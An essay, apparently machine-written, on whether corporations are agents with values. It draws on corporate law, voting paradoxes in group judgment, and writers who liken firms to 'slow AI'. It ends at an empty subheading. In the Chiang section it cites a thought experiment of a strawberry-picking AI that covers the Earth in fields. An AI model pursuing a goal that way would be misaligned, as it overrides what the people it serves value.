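# Can a company be an agent with values? Corporations as artificial agents and the problem of corporate ethics

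## The question and the argument behind it

The question of corporate agency, debated in philosophy, law and lately artificial intelligence (AI), is whether a company can have beliefs and goals and act on them in its own right, or whether talk of what a company wants is only shorthand for what some people in it want. The answer matters for ethics because companies make moral promises but may lack the feelings that support a person's promise. A person who promises not to hurt anyone can usually feel for the people at risk, and feel guilty after hurting them.

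Google's motto is the familiar case, and it is hard to say who made the promise. In 2004, as Google prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time (an initial public offering, or IPO), its co-founder Larry Page wrote to the prospective buyers. His letter, Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, has a short section headed "Don't be evil", an order with no stated subject. Page wrote that "we" will be better served, as shareholders and in other ways, by "a company that does good things for the world", even if that means forgoing some short-term gains. Taken literally, "we" are the people who benefit, and the company is what must behave well. Elsewhere in the letter the speaker is "Sergey and I", meaning Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin, and in another passage it is Google that "has a responsibility to the world". Page also described the attitude as "broadly shared within the company",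 which includes employees who had no part in writing the letter. A year later, in Google's *2004 Founders' Letter*, Brin wrote that Google "is not a single person" but embodies the commitment of thousands. Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* calls the motto "our moral compass", and it is unclear who "our" refers to.

So the promise might belong to the two founders, the management, the staff, the shareholders, or Google itself. The difference hardly mattered on the day of the share sale. Page expected that he, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would control 37.6% of the votes afterwards, and that all executives and directors together would control 61.4%, because many existing holders had shares with ten votes each, while new investors got shares with one. He argued that this arrangement would help Google meet its responsibility to the world. That is a reason to trust the promise while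 those people remain in charge and hold the same views. But a company can continue after its founders retire and its shares change hands, and whether its promise also continues depends on what sort of thing a company is.

### What a firm is

A business corporation, or firm, is a legal entity with its own property, contracts and debts. In *Foundations of Corporate Law*, Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017) find that corporations share five features across market economies: legal personality, limited liability, transferable shares, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

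Suppose Anna holds a tenth of the shares in a bakery company. If Anna goes bankrupt, her creditors can take her shares, but they can't walk off with an oven. Nor can Anna demand a tenth of the ovens for herself; if she wants her money out, she has to find a buyer for the shares. Armour and colleagues call this protection of the firm's property "entity shielding". Limited liability is the same wall from the other side: if the bakery fails, the flour supplier can claim the ovens but not Anna's house. (A supplier can at least charge more for the risk. A pedestrian whom the delivery van knocks down had no such chance, and Armour and colleagues doubt that limited liability towards accident victims is a necessary part of the corporate form, or even a socially valuable one.)

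These rules make a firm's contracts quite reliable promises. Armour and colleagues point out that the contracts are credible because a definite pool of assets backs them. It is also clear who made the promise. If the bakery doesn't pay for its flour, the supplier sues the bakery and needn't track down Anna or any other owner. A motto normally has no assets backing it and gives people no one to sue if it is broken.

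The law also fixes who may act for the firm. Delaware, for example, is the legal home of many large American companies. Under the *General Corporation Law* in the state's code, every corporation can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. It also has "perpetual succession", meaning it continues indefinitely unless its founding document sets a limit. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them, with or without a reason, but only the board has authority to run the business, as the legal textbook Open Casebook explains. The board appoints officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), who run the firm from day to day and hire everyone else. The firm's members, the people through whom it acts, are its directors, managers and employees, not its shareholders as such.

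Some details of Delaware's corporate statute matter for corporate ethics. The Delaware Code requires directors to be human beings, but the board's decision is not simply what its members think. By default, five directors on a board of nine make a quorum, and three votes from those five are the act of the whole board, even though the other six directors never voted for it. A failure to elect officers "shall not dissolve or otherwise affect the corporation", and the firm keeps its debts even if all its people leave. According to *The Delaware Way*, an official state summary, directors owe loyalty and care to "the corporation and its stockholders", which treats the firm as having a claim of its own alongside its shareholders. The Code also lets a firm give its purpose as "any lawful act or activity", so any values the firm has need not come from its founding document.

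### Legal persons, agents, moral agents and conscious beings

Being a legal person, being able to make promises and being answerable for them are different statuses, and in ordinary cases something can have one without another. The fact that a corporation is a legal person therefore doesn't settle whether it can be an agent with values.

A legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties of its own. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) lists temples in India and a river in New Zealand as existing examples. An agent is something that represents how the world is, has goals for how it should be, and acts on both together. The river does none of this, so it is a legal person but not an agent, and people have to go to court on its behalf. A cat stalking a bird is an agent, but in most places it is not a legal person.

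The cat isn't a moral agent either. A moral agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and others can fairly hold it responsible, which makes no sense with a cat. Consciousness, the capacity to feel anything at all, is also distinct from moral agency. A newborn baby feels hunger and pain long before it can weigh a moral reason. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, also uses newborns to make the point that even in law, having rights is separate from being able to sign for things. A chess program, by contrast, pursues a goal competently, but few people think it feels anything when it loses.

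There is no agreed example of a moral agent that is not conscious, but a firm is one of the main candidates. Fourie treats the legal agency of corporations as conventional and their moral agency as contested: some philosophers hold that a well-organised group can be a moral agent without group consciousness, while others deny moral agency to groups and robots alike.

Lawyers have mostly managed without an answer. Chesterman sets out the rival theories of what the corporate "person" is. On the aggregate theory, it is shorthand for a web of private arrangements among people, so "Google promised" means that certain people did. On fiction theories, the state creates it and the legislature decides what kind of existence it has. Realists hold that a corporation acquires interests and an identity of its own, and the strongest form of realism holds that it is a moral person too. Realism has appealed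 less to judges and legislators than to theorists. For Armour and colleagues, legal personality is only a "handy label" for a bundle of rules about assets, authority and lawsuits. An ordinary English partnership can have the whole bundle even though lawyers commonly say that it has no legal personality. A label like that leaves open whether a corporation can have feelings or a conscience.

### The argument

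AI researchers came to the subject from a different side. They worry about alignment: the problem of getting an artificial agent to pursue what people want or ought to want. The more capable the agent, the more it matters if its goals are slightly off, and writing "do no harm" into its instructions achieves little unless something in the system gives those words weight. Several writers noticed that this description fits large companies rather well, among them the novelist Charles Stross, who calls corporations "slow AI". Put strictly, the resulting doubt about corporate promises runs like this:

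1. A large firm is an agent in its own right.
2. It is more capable than any individual in some respects.
3. Its operative goals, meaning what its decisions in fact promote, are not simply its members' goals.
4. An ethical commitment can bind only an agent capable of empathy.
5. A firm has no such capacity.
6. Therefore a firm's ethical commitments do not bind it.

Premises 4 and 5 are enough to entail 6. The other premises make that conclusion worrying. If a firm were not an agent, 6 would be true but fairly harmless, because the promise not to be evil would have been made by human beings, who have consciences, and we should hold those people to it. If a firm's goals were just its members' goals, hiring decent people would be enough to get a decent firm. Premise 2 matters because a powerful agent without a conscience is a danger rather than a nuisance.

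The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) comes closest to stating the argument in one place, in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. He takes a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent, anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, and observes that corporations meet it. The definition is broad enough that a thermostat arguably meets it too, but Kuipers adds that firms also store knowledge, draw inferences and plan. As evidence that a corporation is a distinct agent from its members, he cites Apple's removal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which he argues could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent.

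That shows that Apple was distinct from Steve Jobs, but not yet that it was anything more than the executives and directors who prevailed over him. Kuipers anticipates this objection and replies that the office politics *were* the firm making up its mind, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a person does. Whether the comparison holds is the oldest dispute in the subject, and Fourie reports the two classic positions. The philosopher Peter French held that a firm's organization chart and decision rules turn many people's intentions into one corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez answered that actions begin only in the members, and that a firm has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

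Premise 2 is the least problematic, as long as "in some respects" is read as a real limit. *are corporations superintelligent*, a short online explainer, gives the examples of designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once, which no individual could do. Both jobs can be split into many pieces small enough for one person. But adding people doesn't make anybody think faster, as Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* points out. Kuipers himself thinks firms have far less imagination than individuals.

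Premise 3 is easier to illustrate than to prove. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), gives the example of an imaginary Apple employee called Joe, who wants more money for himself, while Apple pursues more money for Apple. One commenter replied that money for Apple is really money for its shareholders, who are human beings with ordinary reasons to want it. Kuipers's answer is that shareholder value consists of assets under the firm's control, and the firm itself would be at risk if all the shareholders tried to cash it in. A firm therefore has an interest, for its own survival, in persuading its owners to keep their money invested.

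Premises 4 and 5 are the most open to dispute, partly because both contain ambiguous words. "Bind" can mean that the firm has an obligation, or that the promise influences what the firm does. It can also mean that a court will enforce the promise, but that can't be the sense in question, because courts enforce contracts against firms without asking whether they feel anything. Kuipers's reasoning concerns influence on behaviour. He says that where the law is silent, societies control bad behaviour by disapproval, which works because the target feels shame and guilt. He thinks a firm is unlikely to be conscious in any meaningful sense, so disapproval can't affect it in this way. Even if he is right, the firm might still have an obligation and reliably ignore it. Concluding that it has no obligation requires a further claim, that only those who can have such feelings can have moral obligations,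 and philosophers disagree about that even for human beings who lack empathy.

"Empathy" is also ambiguous. It may mean feeling something of what another person feels (affective empathy), or working out what they feel without necessarily sharing the feeling or caring about it (cognitive empathy). Neither is quite the same as concern, which is giving weight to another's welfare for its own sake. The argument is valid only if "empathy" means the same thing in premises 4 and 5. If it means affective empathy, premise 5 looks strong but premise 4 looks doubtful, because a person might keep a promise out of principle and feel very little. If it means cognitive empathy, premise 5 is doubtful, because large firms pay whole departments to find out what customers think and feel. Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does in a system rather than by what the system is made of, can question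 premise 5 even for guilt, if a firm has procedures that serve the same function as guilt in a person.

Kuipers grants that a firm as such has no conscience, but he denies that it must behave like a psychopath. He reads American case law as leaving directors free to consider employees, customers and the environment, so long as they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interest. He also points out that a firm has no imagination of its own and relies on the imagination of people like Steve Jobs. He suggests that it could perhaps rely on people for a moral sense in the same way.

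## When a group is an agent in its own right

Kuipers treats the boardroom quarrel over Steve Jobs as Apple making up its mind. If that is right, something must distinguish a firm's decision from a number of people getting their way. Peter French proposed an answer in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). According to Fourie, French argues that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is an organisational chart, which sets out the firm's posts and who answers to whom. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the firm's own. Some of these rules are procedural, like Delaware's default quorum, under which three votes can be the act of a board of nine. Others concern policy. A decision counts as the firm's only if it also fits the firm's established aims.

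French relied on the philosopher Donald Davidson's idea that one event can have several true descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. Someone who presses a doorbell may, with a single movement of a finger, ring it on purpose and wake a baby by accident. Suppose that a director, Maria, raises her hand at a board meeting, and with her vote the firm buys a copper mine. Maria's reason may be to please the chairman. The firm's reason, stated in the proposal, is that it needs cheaper copper. On French's view both descriptions are true, and the firm's reason is not a distorted version of Maria's. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, quotes French's conclusion that a corporation is "an entity that is itself an individual".

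The rule about policy causes trouble. If a decision that violates established policy isn't the firm's, then a firm with a strict safety policy can never choose to sell something dangerous. The decision would have to be attributed to some of its employees, which would let the firm escape blame. Charts also tend to show how decisions ought to happen, which may not be how they do happen. But the main difficulty is that a group can have rules of this kind without being an agent. The rules of an election turn millions of votes into one result, and nobody concludes that the electorate is an agent. Nothing guarantees that this year's result will make sense alongside last year's, and an agent needs something like that guarantee.

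### Getting a coherent view out of several people

In *Group agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that there really are agents "over and above the individual agents who compose them". Coherence is central to their theory. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List relies on the familiar conditions for agency (beliefs, goals and a capacity to act on the two together), whatever the agent is made of. He meets them himself when he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and gets some. A firm might meet the same conditions with accounts and sales forecasts as beliefs, targets and budgets as goals, and staff to act on them.

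Many groups fail the test. When workers go on strike or villagers cooperate on some public good, List thinks the agents are still the individual people, even if they share an intention. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street don't even share an intention. A firm, however, can remain an agent even if its members quarrel about its direction for years, as long as its overall behaviour still makes sense as the pursuit of goals.

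Beliefs can't guide action if they contradict each other, though, and a firm's beliefs have to come from its members somehow. The obvious method is to take a vote on each question. Suppose that a board of three has agreed to launch a product only if it is both safe and legal, and the directors see the matter like this:

| | Safe? | Legal? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
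| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If a board decides every question by majority vote, its views can be inconsistent even when each director's views are consistent. The board can hold that a product is safe and legal, that safe and legal products should go on sale, and that this product should not go on sale.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. (Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges, where a majority can find that there was a valid contract, a majority can find that the defendant breached it, and a majority can still find that he isn't liable.) If the board goes by the votes on the launch itself, it rejects a product that meets both of its own requirements. If it votes only on safety and legality and lets its rule settle the rest, it launches the product over the objections of two of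 its three directors.

A company can even adopt a view that none of its members holds. List and Pettit describe a worker-owned company whose members are deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The workers agree that the sacrifice is worth making if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose there are three workers and each doubts a different one of these premises. Each premise then has the support of two workers, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. If the company decides by majority vote on each premise, it will conclude that the sacrifice is worth making.

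Such patterns of votes may be rare at any single meeting, but the connected questions needn't come up together. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. The members may well oppose that, but by then the party has publicly committed itself to the tax cut and the defence spending. A firm is in this position whenever a new question touches on its existing contracts, budgets or policies. It can revise an old decision or accept what follows from it, but it can't settle every question by a fresh majority vote and expect its decisions to be consistent.

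### The impossibility theorem

A cleverer voting method might seem to be the solution. List and Pettit proved that, within certain limits, there isn't one. Take a group of at least two people who must judge two independent claims, such as "it is safe" and "it is legal", and also the claim that both are true. Suppose that each person's judgments are complete (for every claim, she accepts either it or its negation), consistent (she never accepts both) and deductively closed (she accepts whatever follows from the claims that she accepts). The group's judgments should have these properties too, and the method for reaching them should meet three conditions:

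- *Universal domain*: the method works for every possible combination of rational individual views, however much the members disagree.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which views, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on what the members think about that claim, and it does so in the same way for every claim.

No method can satisfy all these conditions. The proof is short for a board of three. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so if two claims have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. In the example, "it is safe", "it is legal" and "it is not both safe and legal" each have two supporters, so the board must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it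 to accept the negation of the last one, that the product is both safe and legal. This implies that the product is safe, which the board has declined to accept.

For larger odd numbers, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both claims and one who rejects both. For even numbers, they split the group equally over whether the product is both safe and legal, so the group has to accept both that claim and its negation, or neither. The proof doesn't depend on majority rule, so two-thirds and unanimity rules fail as well.

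Groups do reach coherent decisions, of course. They manage it by giving up one of the conditions, and each has its price.

A board can give up universal domain and rely on its members not to disagree in ways that make the majority's views inconsistent. List and Pettit explain that majority voting is safe if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority view is then the view of the person in the middle. A, B and C cannot be lined up this way. Discussion may bring members' views into such an order, but this method is not much help if it doesn't.

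Another way out is to give up anonymity and put someone in charge. List and Pettit think that many corporate bodies work this way, with directors having implicit authority to stop the firm from contradicting itself, though shareholders can revolt as a last resort. Other people's views then count for less, or for nothing. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) reports a later theorem by Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees, which shows that if a group drops anonymity and keeps every other condition, it must be a dictatorship, meaning that its judgments are always those of one fixed person. A firm that adopts all of its founder's judgments may be consistent, but it holds no opinion that the founder lacks, so there is little reason to count it as an agent in addition to the founder.

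List thinks the most promising condition to relax is systematicity, in particular the part that makes the judgment on each claim independent of opinions about other claims. A group relaxes it by voting on the premises and deducing the conclusion. But people may disagree about which claims are the premises. B might start from a firm conviction that the launch is a mistake and reason backwards, treating safety or legality as still open to question. Whoever decides which questions come first can therefore influence the answer. Members can also gain by lying. C thinks that the product is legal but dangerous, yet if C votes honestly, it goes on sale. By pretending to think it illegal, C can make legality fail by two votes to one and stop the launch. List also describes methods that look for a compromise by choosing the consistent set of judgments with the fewest total disagreements with the members'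 judgments. For this board, the views of A, B and C tie.

A group can also leave some questions undecided. If it accepts a claim only when more than two-thirds of its members do, its judgments on claims connected like these won't contradict each other. On a board of three, that requires unanimity, and since A, B and C don't all agree on anything, the board would have no view on safety, legality or the launch. List suggests that this approach may suit bodies with a strongly consensual culture, such as the UN Security Council, though it risks stalemate. The remaining options are to tolerate contradictions or to ignore what follows from the group's own judgments. List and Pettit think hardly any group would want either, since such judgments could not guide action.

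The premise-by-premise method gives a group a view of its own. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgment on a claim can't in general be a function of the members' judgments on that same claim. On the board above, one director is for the launch and two are against it. The same is true of a board where A says yes to both questions and B and C say no to both. Yet if both boards decide by premises, only the original board launches the product. A survey of directors about the launch would therefore not reveal the board's judgment on it unless the survey also asked about safety and legality. List and Pettit say that the group's judgments depend on its members' judgments "set-wise" and not "proposition-wise".

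Philosophers dispute how much this establishes. *Group agency* further concludes that facts about group agents don't readily reduce to facts about individuals, and that no one can predict a group's attitudes from those of its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) contends that this inference is invalid. The objection looks right for a small board. Anyone who knows what A, B and C think about safety and legality, and which procedure they follow, can easily work out the board's decision. The dilemma shows that a group can hold a view that most of its members reject, but the view still comes from them. List would partly agree, since *Group agency and social ontology* describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations.

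### Acme and its employees

One ordinary reason a firm's values differ from those of its people is that people at work do what the job requires. Voting paradoxes are probably not the main reason.

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, describe an imaginary maker of industrial chemicals called Acme. Acme has beliefs about its business, for instance that new products are a good way to increase profit, and its goals are to be profitable and environmentally responsible. It has just adopted a plan for a new product line. Acme will probably weaken its environmental commitment if the environmentally responsible version proves very expensive, and advertise the commitment and give it a larger role if that version proves very popular. We can easily predict both responses from Acme's beliefs and goals, without knowing what its employees care about.

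Now the board considers making steel additives. The directors needn't have any feelings about steel additives, because their job is to work out what Acme should do given its existing commitments and vote accordingly, much as a lawyer works out what would serve a client. Björnsson and Hess point out that directors who care about the environment could therefore vote to abandon Acme's environmental commitment because it conflicts with profit, which ranks higher among Acme's goals. Acme would then no longer believe that the environment matters, even though every director still did.

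The same thing can happen without anyone deciding it. Subordinates usually prepare the proposals that go to a board, and they discard some options as they do. Björnsson and Hess observe that a board of environmentalists might approve a harmful plan because a cleaner one never reached them.

Björnsson and Hess grant that Acme's employees still act for reasons of their own, such as preferring a job to unemployment. They also grant that members often share the firm's goals, either because the firm hired people who already had them or because people absorb them at work. But they reject the inference from "Acme wants X" to "Acme's members want X", or even to "some of Acme's members want X". The conclusion may be true in a given case, but it needs evidence. Somebody presumably wanted Acme to make money when it was founded, but the goal can remain in the budgets, the bonus scheme and the job descriptions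 after that person has left, and people who are indifferent to it can carry it out.

Acme is fictional, and Björnsson and Hess say they are not trying to convince a sceptic that firms are agents. They are setting out a functionalist strategy, which is to describe what beliefs, desires and intentions do in a rational agent and then look for something in a firm that does the same. Whether a particular firm has it is a matter of fact, but the facts they need are not unusual. Most people who have worked in a large organisation have at some point carried out a policy they disliked. The example also adds to the argument about voting, which concerns what a group judges to be true, by showing how a group could have *goals* that its members don't.

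### The sceptics

One long-standing economic account of firms leaves no room for group agency. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), called the firm a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals such as workers, suppliers, lenders and owners. These people have conflicting aims, and the firm's behaviour results from the balance they reach. For Jensen and Meckling, that behaviour is therefore like that of a market, which has no aims of its own. This approach can explain things that would be puzzling if a firm were a single rational agent, such as why its managers have more luxurious offices than profit could justify.

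A firm could be both a nexus of contracts and an agent. Contracts hold it together, but it might still have beliefs and goals in List's sense. Unlike the wheat market, a firm has directors and managers who spend much of their time reconciling its current decisions with its earlier plans. Economists often treat firms as single agents. List notes that the theory of the firm applies the standard rational-actor model to them, and he suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the textbook picture of a self-interested, rational being better than any human does.

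Manuel Velasquez objects, as Fourie reports it, that beliefs and intentions literally reside in a conscious mind, so only individual people have them intrinsically. He allows that firms can have "as-if" intentions, in one of two senses. We may be describing a firm by analogy with a person, or someone, typically the law, may have declared that everyone is to treat the firm as though it had intentions, which is not the same as its having them.

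One objection is that intentions require a conscious mind, and few people believe that firms are conscious. Björnsson and Hess reply that beliefs and intentions can play their role in rational action without conscious experience. Acme's commitments respond to new information, are reasonably coherent and guide what Acme does. For anyone who would rather reserve the word "belief" for conscious beings, Björnsson and Hess offer the phrase "rational equivalents" of beliefs, desires and intentions. The dispute is to that extent about words, but it is substantive when it comes to blame, because an agent without a conscious mind might act rationally and still be the wrong sort of thing to hold morally responsible.

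David Rönnegard argues in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015) that even if firms had intentions, they would lack the autonomy that moral agency requires, because human beings always choose what happens. Björnsson and Hess answer a similar worry by comparing a firm with a person. A woman's decisions depend on countless events inside her that she never chose, but she is still in control of herself if her own commitments and reasoning largely shape those events. In the same way, Acme remains in control despite its members' influence, as long as its commitments largely shape how they exercise that influence.

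Unlike a neuron, an employee can read the plan, dislike it and resign, which weakens the comparison. A firm's control over its own behaviour depends on people's cooperation, and so it comes in degrees. If Acme's chief executive steers every decision to her own advantage, the company's commitments no longer shape much of what it does, and Rönnegard's description fits better than that of Björnsson and Hess.

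A more abstract form of the worry is that Acme's plan seems to have nothing left to cause, because the members already do all the causing. Every barrel of steel additive leaves the factory because somebody filled it and somebody else put it on a lorry. But the plan isn't a separate cause added to the members' actions. Björnsson and Hess allow that Acme's commitments may consist entirely of its members' dispositions and their relations to one another, so that when Acme "shapes" what one employee does, this is just other employees influencing him. Suppose that Tom ordered the barrels. If he had been ill that day, someone else would have ordered them, whereas if Acme had never adopted the plan, nobody would have. Tom's phone call explains why the order went in at ten past nine, but Acme's plan better explains why a chemical firm has started making steel additives. If the plan caused nothing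 because Tom and his colleagues did all the causing, then by the same reasoning a wish for tea would never cause anyone to go to the kitchen, because the person's neurons would do all the causing.

Pankratz reports in *Corporate Agents with Emergent+ Capacities* that critics often call corporate agents "ghostly" or "spooky". But both the voting examples and Acme can be explained without anything besides the members and their arrangements.

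Some individualists also have a moral motive. Fourie cites the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that respect for the individual means accepting that only individuals act and answer for what they do. Lewis has a point, since executives can say "the company decided" to avoid personal blame. But a firm and its people can both be to blame. LeBar reports that List and Pettit hold a corporate body can be responsible even when individuals are responsible for the same misconduct.

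### A real agent or a useful description

List argues that we should take group agents to be real because the behaviour of certain organised groups makes sense only if we ascribe goals and beliefs to them. If we cannot explain how something behaves without ascribing a property to it, we have reason to think it really has that property, though only provisionally, since the theory behind the explanation may turn out to be wrong. Physicists accept gravity and electromagnetic fields on the same grounds.

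Theorists of group agency also use a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" as an agent *is* one. Treating Acme as an agent with beliefs and desires is a good way to guess what it will do if a competitor cuts its prices, whereas treating the solar system as one adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

A follower of Jensen and Meckling will reply that describing Acme as having goals is only convenient. With complete information about every member, contract and conversation, one could explain everything Acme does without mentioning its goals. That may well be true, but complete information about a person's neurons might equally make it unnecessary to mention her goals, and few people conclude that she has none. Even a complete account of the individuals would leave out the fact that Acme would have done much the same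 with different staff. List and Pettit make a similar point in a passage LeBar quotes, where they say that group agents behave in patterned ways that an observer who looks only at individuals will miss.

So the choice between a real agent and a useful description is partly a false one. The description is useful because it picks out a stable combination of records, rules, plans and people's habit of following them, which is real enough to outlast everyone who was there when it began. A large, well-organised firm is an agent, and its goals can differ from its members' goals, so the first premise of the argument about corporate promises is true of it in the sense the argument needs. Whether the firm has a mind in any richer sense is a separate question, and the voting theorems are irrelevant to it.

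It also follows that incorporation alone doesn't make a company an agent. A consultant who sets up a company for tax reasons and employs only himself has created a new legal person but not a new agent. A firm whose departments work from incompatible plans, with nobody to reconcile them, is at best a poor agent.

A group agent can have a motto as one of its own commitments. "Don't be evil" is Google's own commitment if employees consult it when deciding what to propose and managers treat it as a premise when deciding what to approve, even if some of them privately find it silly. The board could also vote to drop the motto even if every member cherished it.

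## In what respects a large firm is superhuman

An agent need not be clever. A board of three directors can count as a group agent because it keeps its judgments consistent, even if any one of them would make better decisions alone. The second premise of the argument about corporate promises is that a large firm is more capable than any individual in some respects, and much depends on which respects those are. Most writers who compare firms with AI have wanted to show that firms are powerful or alien, and only a few ask how intelligent firms are.

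### How firms came to be called slow AI

Charles Stross arrived at the comparison in two stages. The first was a December 2010 blog post about why so many people feel that voting changes nothing. As Frase (2010) summarises it in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, Stross's answer was that corporations had taken power from people, first by becoming legal persons and then by corrupting democratic politics. Stross called the corporation a "hive organism" that doesn't share human priorities. Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) reprints his conclusion that the world now has a state "structured for the benefit of non-human entities with non-human goals". The post as quoted there has nothing about AI and very little about intelligence. Stross listed the advantages as media reach, money to sue critics, and the ability to make life pleasant for executives and politicians who cooperate.

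The economist Paul Krugman objected, in a passage that Futurismic also reprints, that greedy individuals caused the recent financial crisis by using corporations to enrich themselves, often ruining the corporations. His examples were Lehman Brothers, AIG and Anglo Irish Bank, and he may well be right about those three. A firm whose executives loot it is hardly an agent with its own goals, and any cunning it shows is theirs. But he chose firms that collapsed or needed rescuing, and most large firms have done neither.

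In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to hackers at the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig in December 2017, Stross described corporations as very old, very slow AIs. He dated their invention to somewhere between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let people register a company for a fee instead of requiring a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He read out an eighteenth-century definition of a corporation, as many individuals united into one body that can in several respects act as an individual, and asked whether it sounded like a piece of software. He argued that a firm pursues goals and can replace any of its human parts, including the chief executive, with another human or, increasingly, with a program. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) reports that he also said technology billionaires who dread runaway AI are really afraid of the businesses they nominally command.

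The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published a similar argument in the same month, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that such a machine could solve problems beyond any human yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then it struck him that companies are already like this. They lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. He grants that the people in charge presumably have insight, but thinks that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang's main claim is therefore about a weakness, since the firm he describes is worse than most adults at something that matters a great deal for ethics.

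Chiang also suggested that fears of superintelligent AI reveal more about technologists than about AI. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander rejected that inference in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on the grounds that nobody doubts that black holes exist because the Pentagon's budget resembles one. But the two men largely agree about firms. Alexander counts both corporations and future AIs as "non-human optimizers", things that push relentlessly towards one result and ignore most of what people value. On his account, a firm can know nearly everything its employees know and act on very little of it. Facebook, he writes, "knows" that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because it is made of people who know it, but it has no incentive to use that knowledge.

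*The UFAI among us* argues that corporations have more intellectual capacity than a person but are poor designs for an AI. They pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly, and they are even worse at combining small hints from many people. Suppose twenty salespeople each see one customer hesitate over a price. No single case is worth reporting, so head office may never learn that the price is too high. In the comments, the author admits using the label "unfriendly AI" more for its emotional impact than for its accuracy.

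Kuipers counts firms as intelligent agents without a conscience, but his evidence mostly shows their power, which is easy to confuse with intelligence. He says large firms negotiate with sovereign states as peers, and are weaker than a few states but stronger than most. Someone who inherits a billion pounds can hire lawyers, buy newspapers and outlast opponents without being cleverer than they are, and so can a firm. Whether a firm is *superhuman*, and not just rich, depends on what it can do that a person can't.

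### Aircraft and Go

In his checklist of abilities on Arbital, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that whether a firm can far outperform a person depends on whether the task can be split up. He expects the best passenger aircraft Boeing can design to be far better than the best any one of its engineers could design. One group can work on the wings while another works on the wiring, as long as each knows how its part must fit the others. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, makes a similar point about rockets. A firm that employs an engine expert and an aerodynamics expert is as good at each subject as its expert, and there may be no individual who is that good at both. But the firm is no better at engines than its engine expert, so specialisation gives it breadth.

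Yudkowsky's contrasting case is a company the size of Microsoft that had to play the board game Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best humans. It could play about as well as the strongest player on its staff but probably not much better, so it would lose to the world champion. Giving each corner of the board to a different team would be useless, because the right move in one corner depends on the position in the others, and somebody has to consider the whole board.

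Both Yudkowsky and Miles mention a real contest of this kind, in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet. This is suggestive, but it was one game, and a crowd on the internet is not organised like a firm, which would put its best player in charge. A crowd that votes on each move separately may start with one plan and continue with another, for the same reason that a board can contradict itself if it decides every question by majority vote.

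Whether this matters depends on how much of a firm's work is like chess. Yudkowsky thinks that large strategic decisions are closer to Go than to aircraft design, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their cleverest employee and often seem worse than their chief executives. Miles likewise thinks that when a company outsmarts its competitors, the credit usually belongs to a few unusually clever people at the top. Neither offers data, and the comparison with the chief executive understates the firm's contribution a little. If Acme, the imaginary chemical maker, were deciding whether to build a factory in Poland, its staff could estimate the costs, read the planning law and study the competition at the same time. Its chief executive might then make a better decision than a committee would, but she would be relying on the staff's work, without which she would know much less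 about Poland.

An article on AISafety.info, an introductory site about AI risk, applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three types of superintelligence to corporations. A system with speed superintelligence would think much faster than people do, one with quality superintelligence would think better, and one with collective superintelligence would get its advantage from combining many minds. Firms come closest to the collective type, although Bostrom reserves even that name for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups. According to the article, firms don't have the other two types at all, and ten thousand average physicists working together probably couldn't have been the first to discover general relativity, as Einstein did.

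A reader of the AISafety.info article replied that this underrates organisation. Perhaps a clever enough arrangement of ordinary minds could imitate a greater one, much as individually stupid neurons make up an intelligent brain. Nobody has shown that this is impossible. But neurons exchange signals many times a second, while physicists exchange emails and drafts, so a great deal gets lost or delayed. No existing firm is an obvious example of such an arrangement.

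### The best of a thousand ideas

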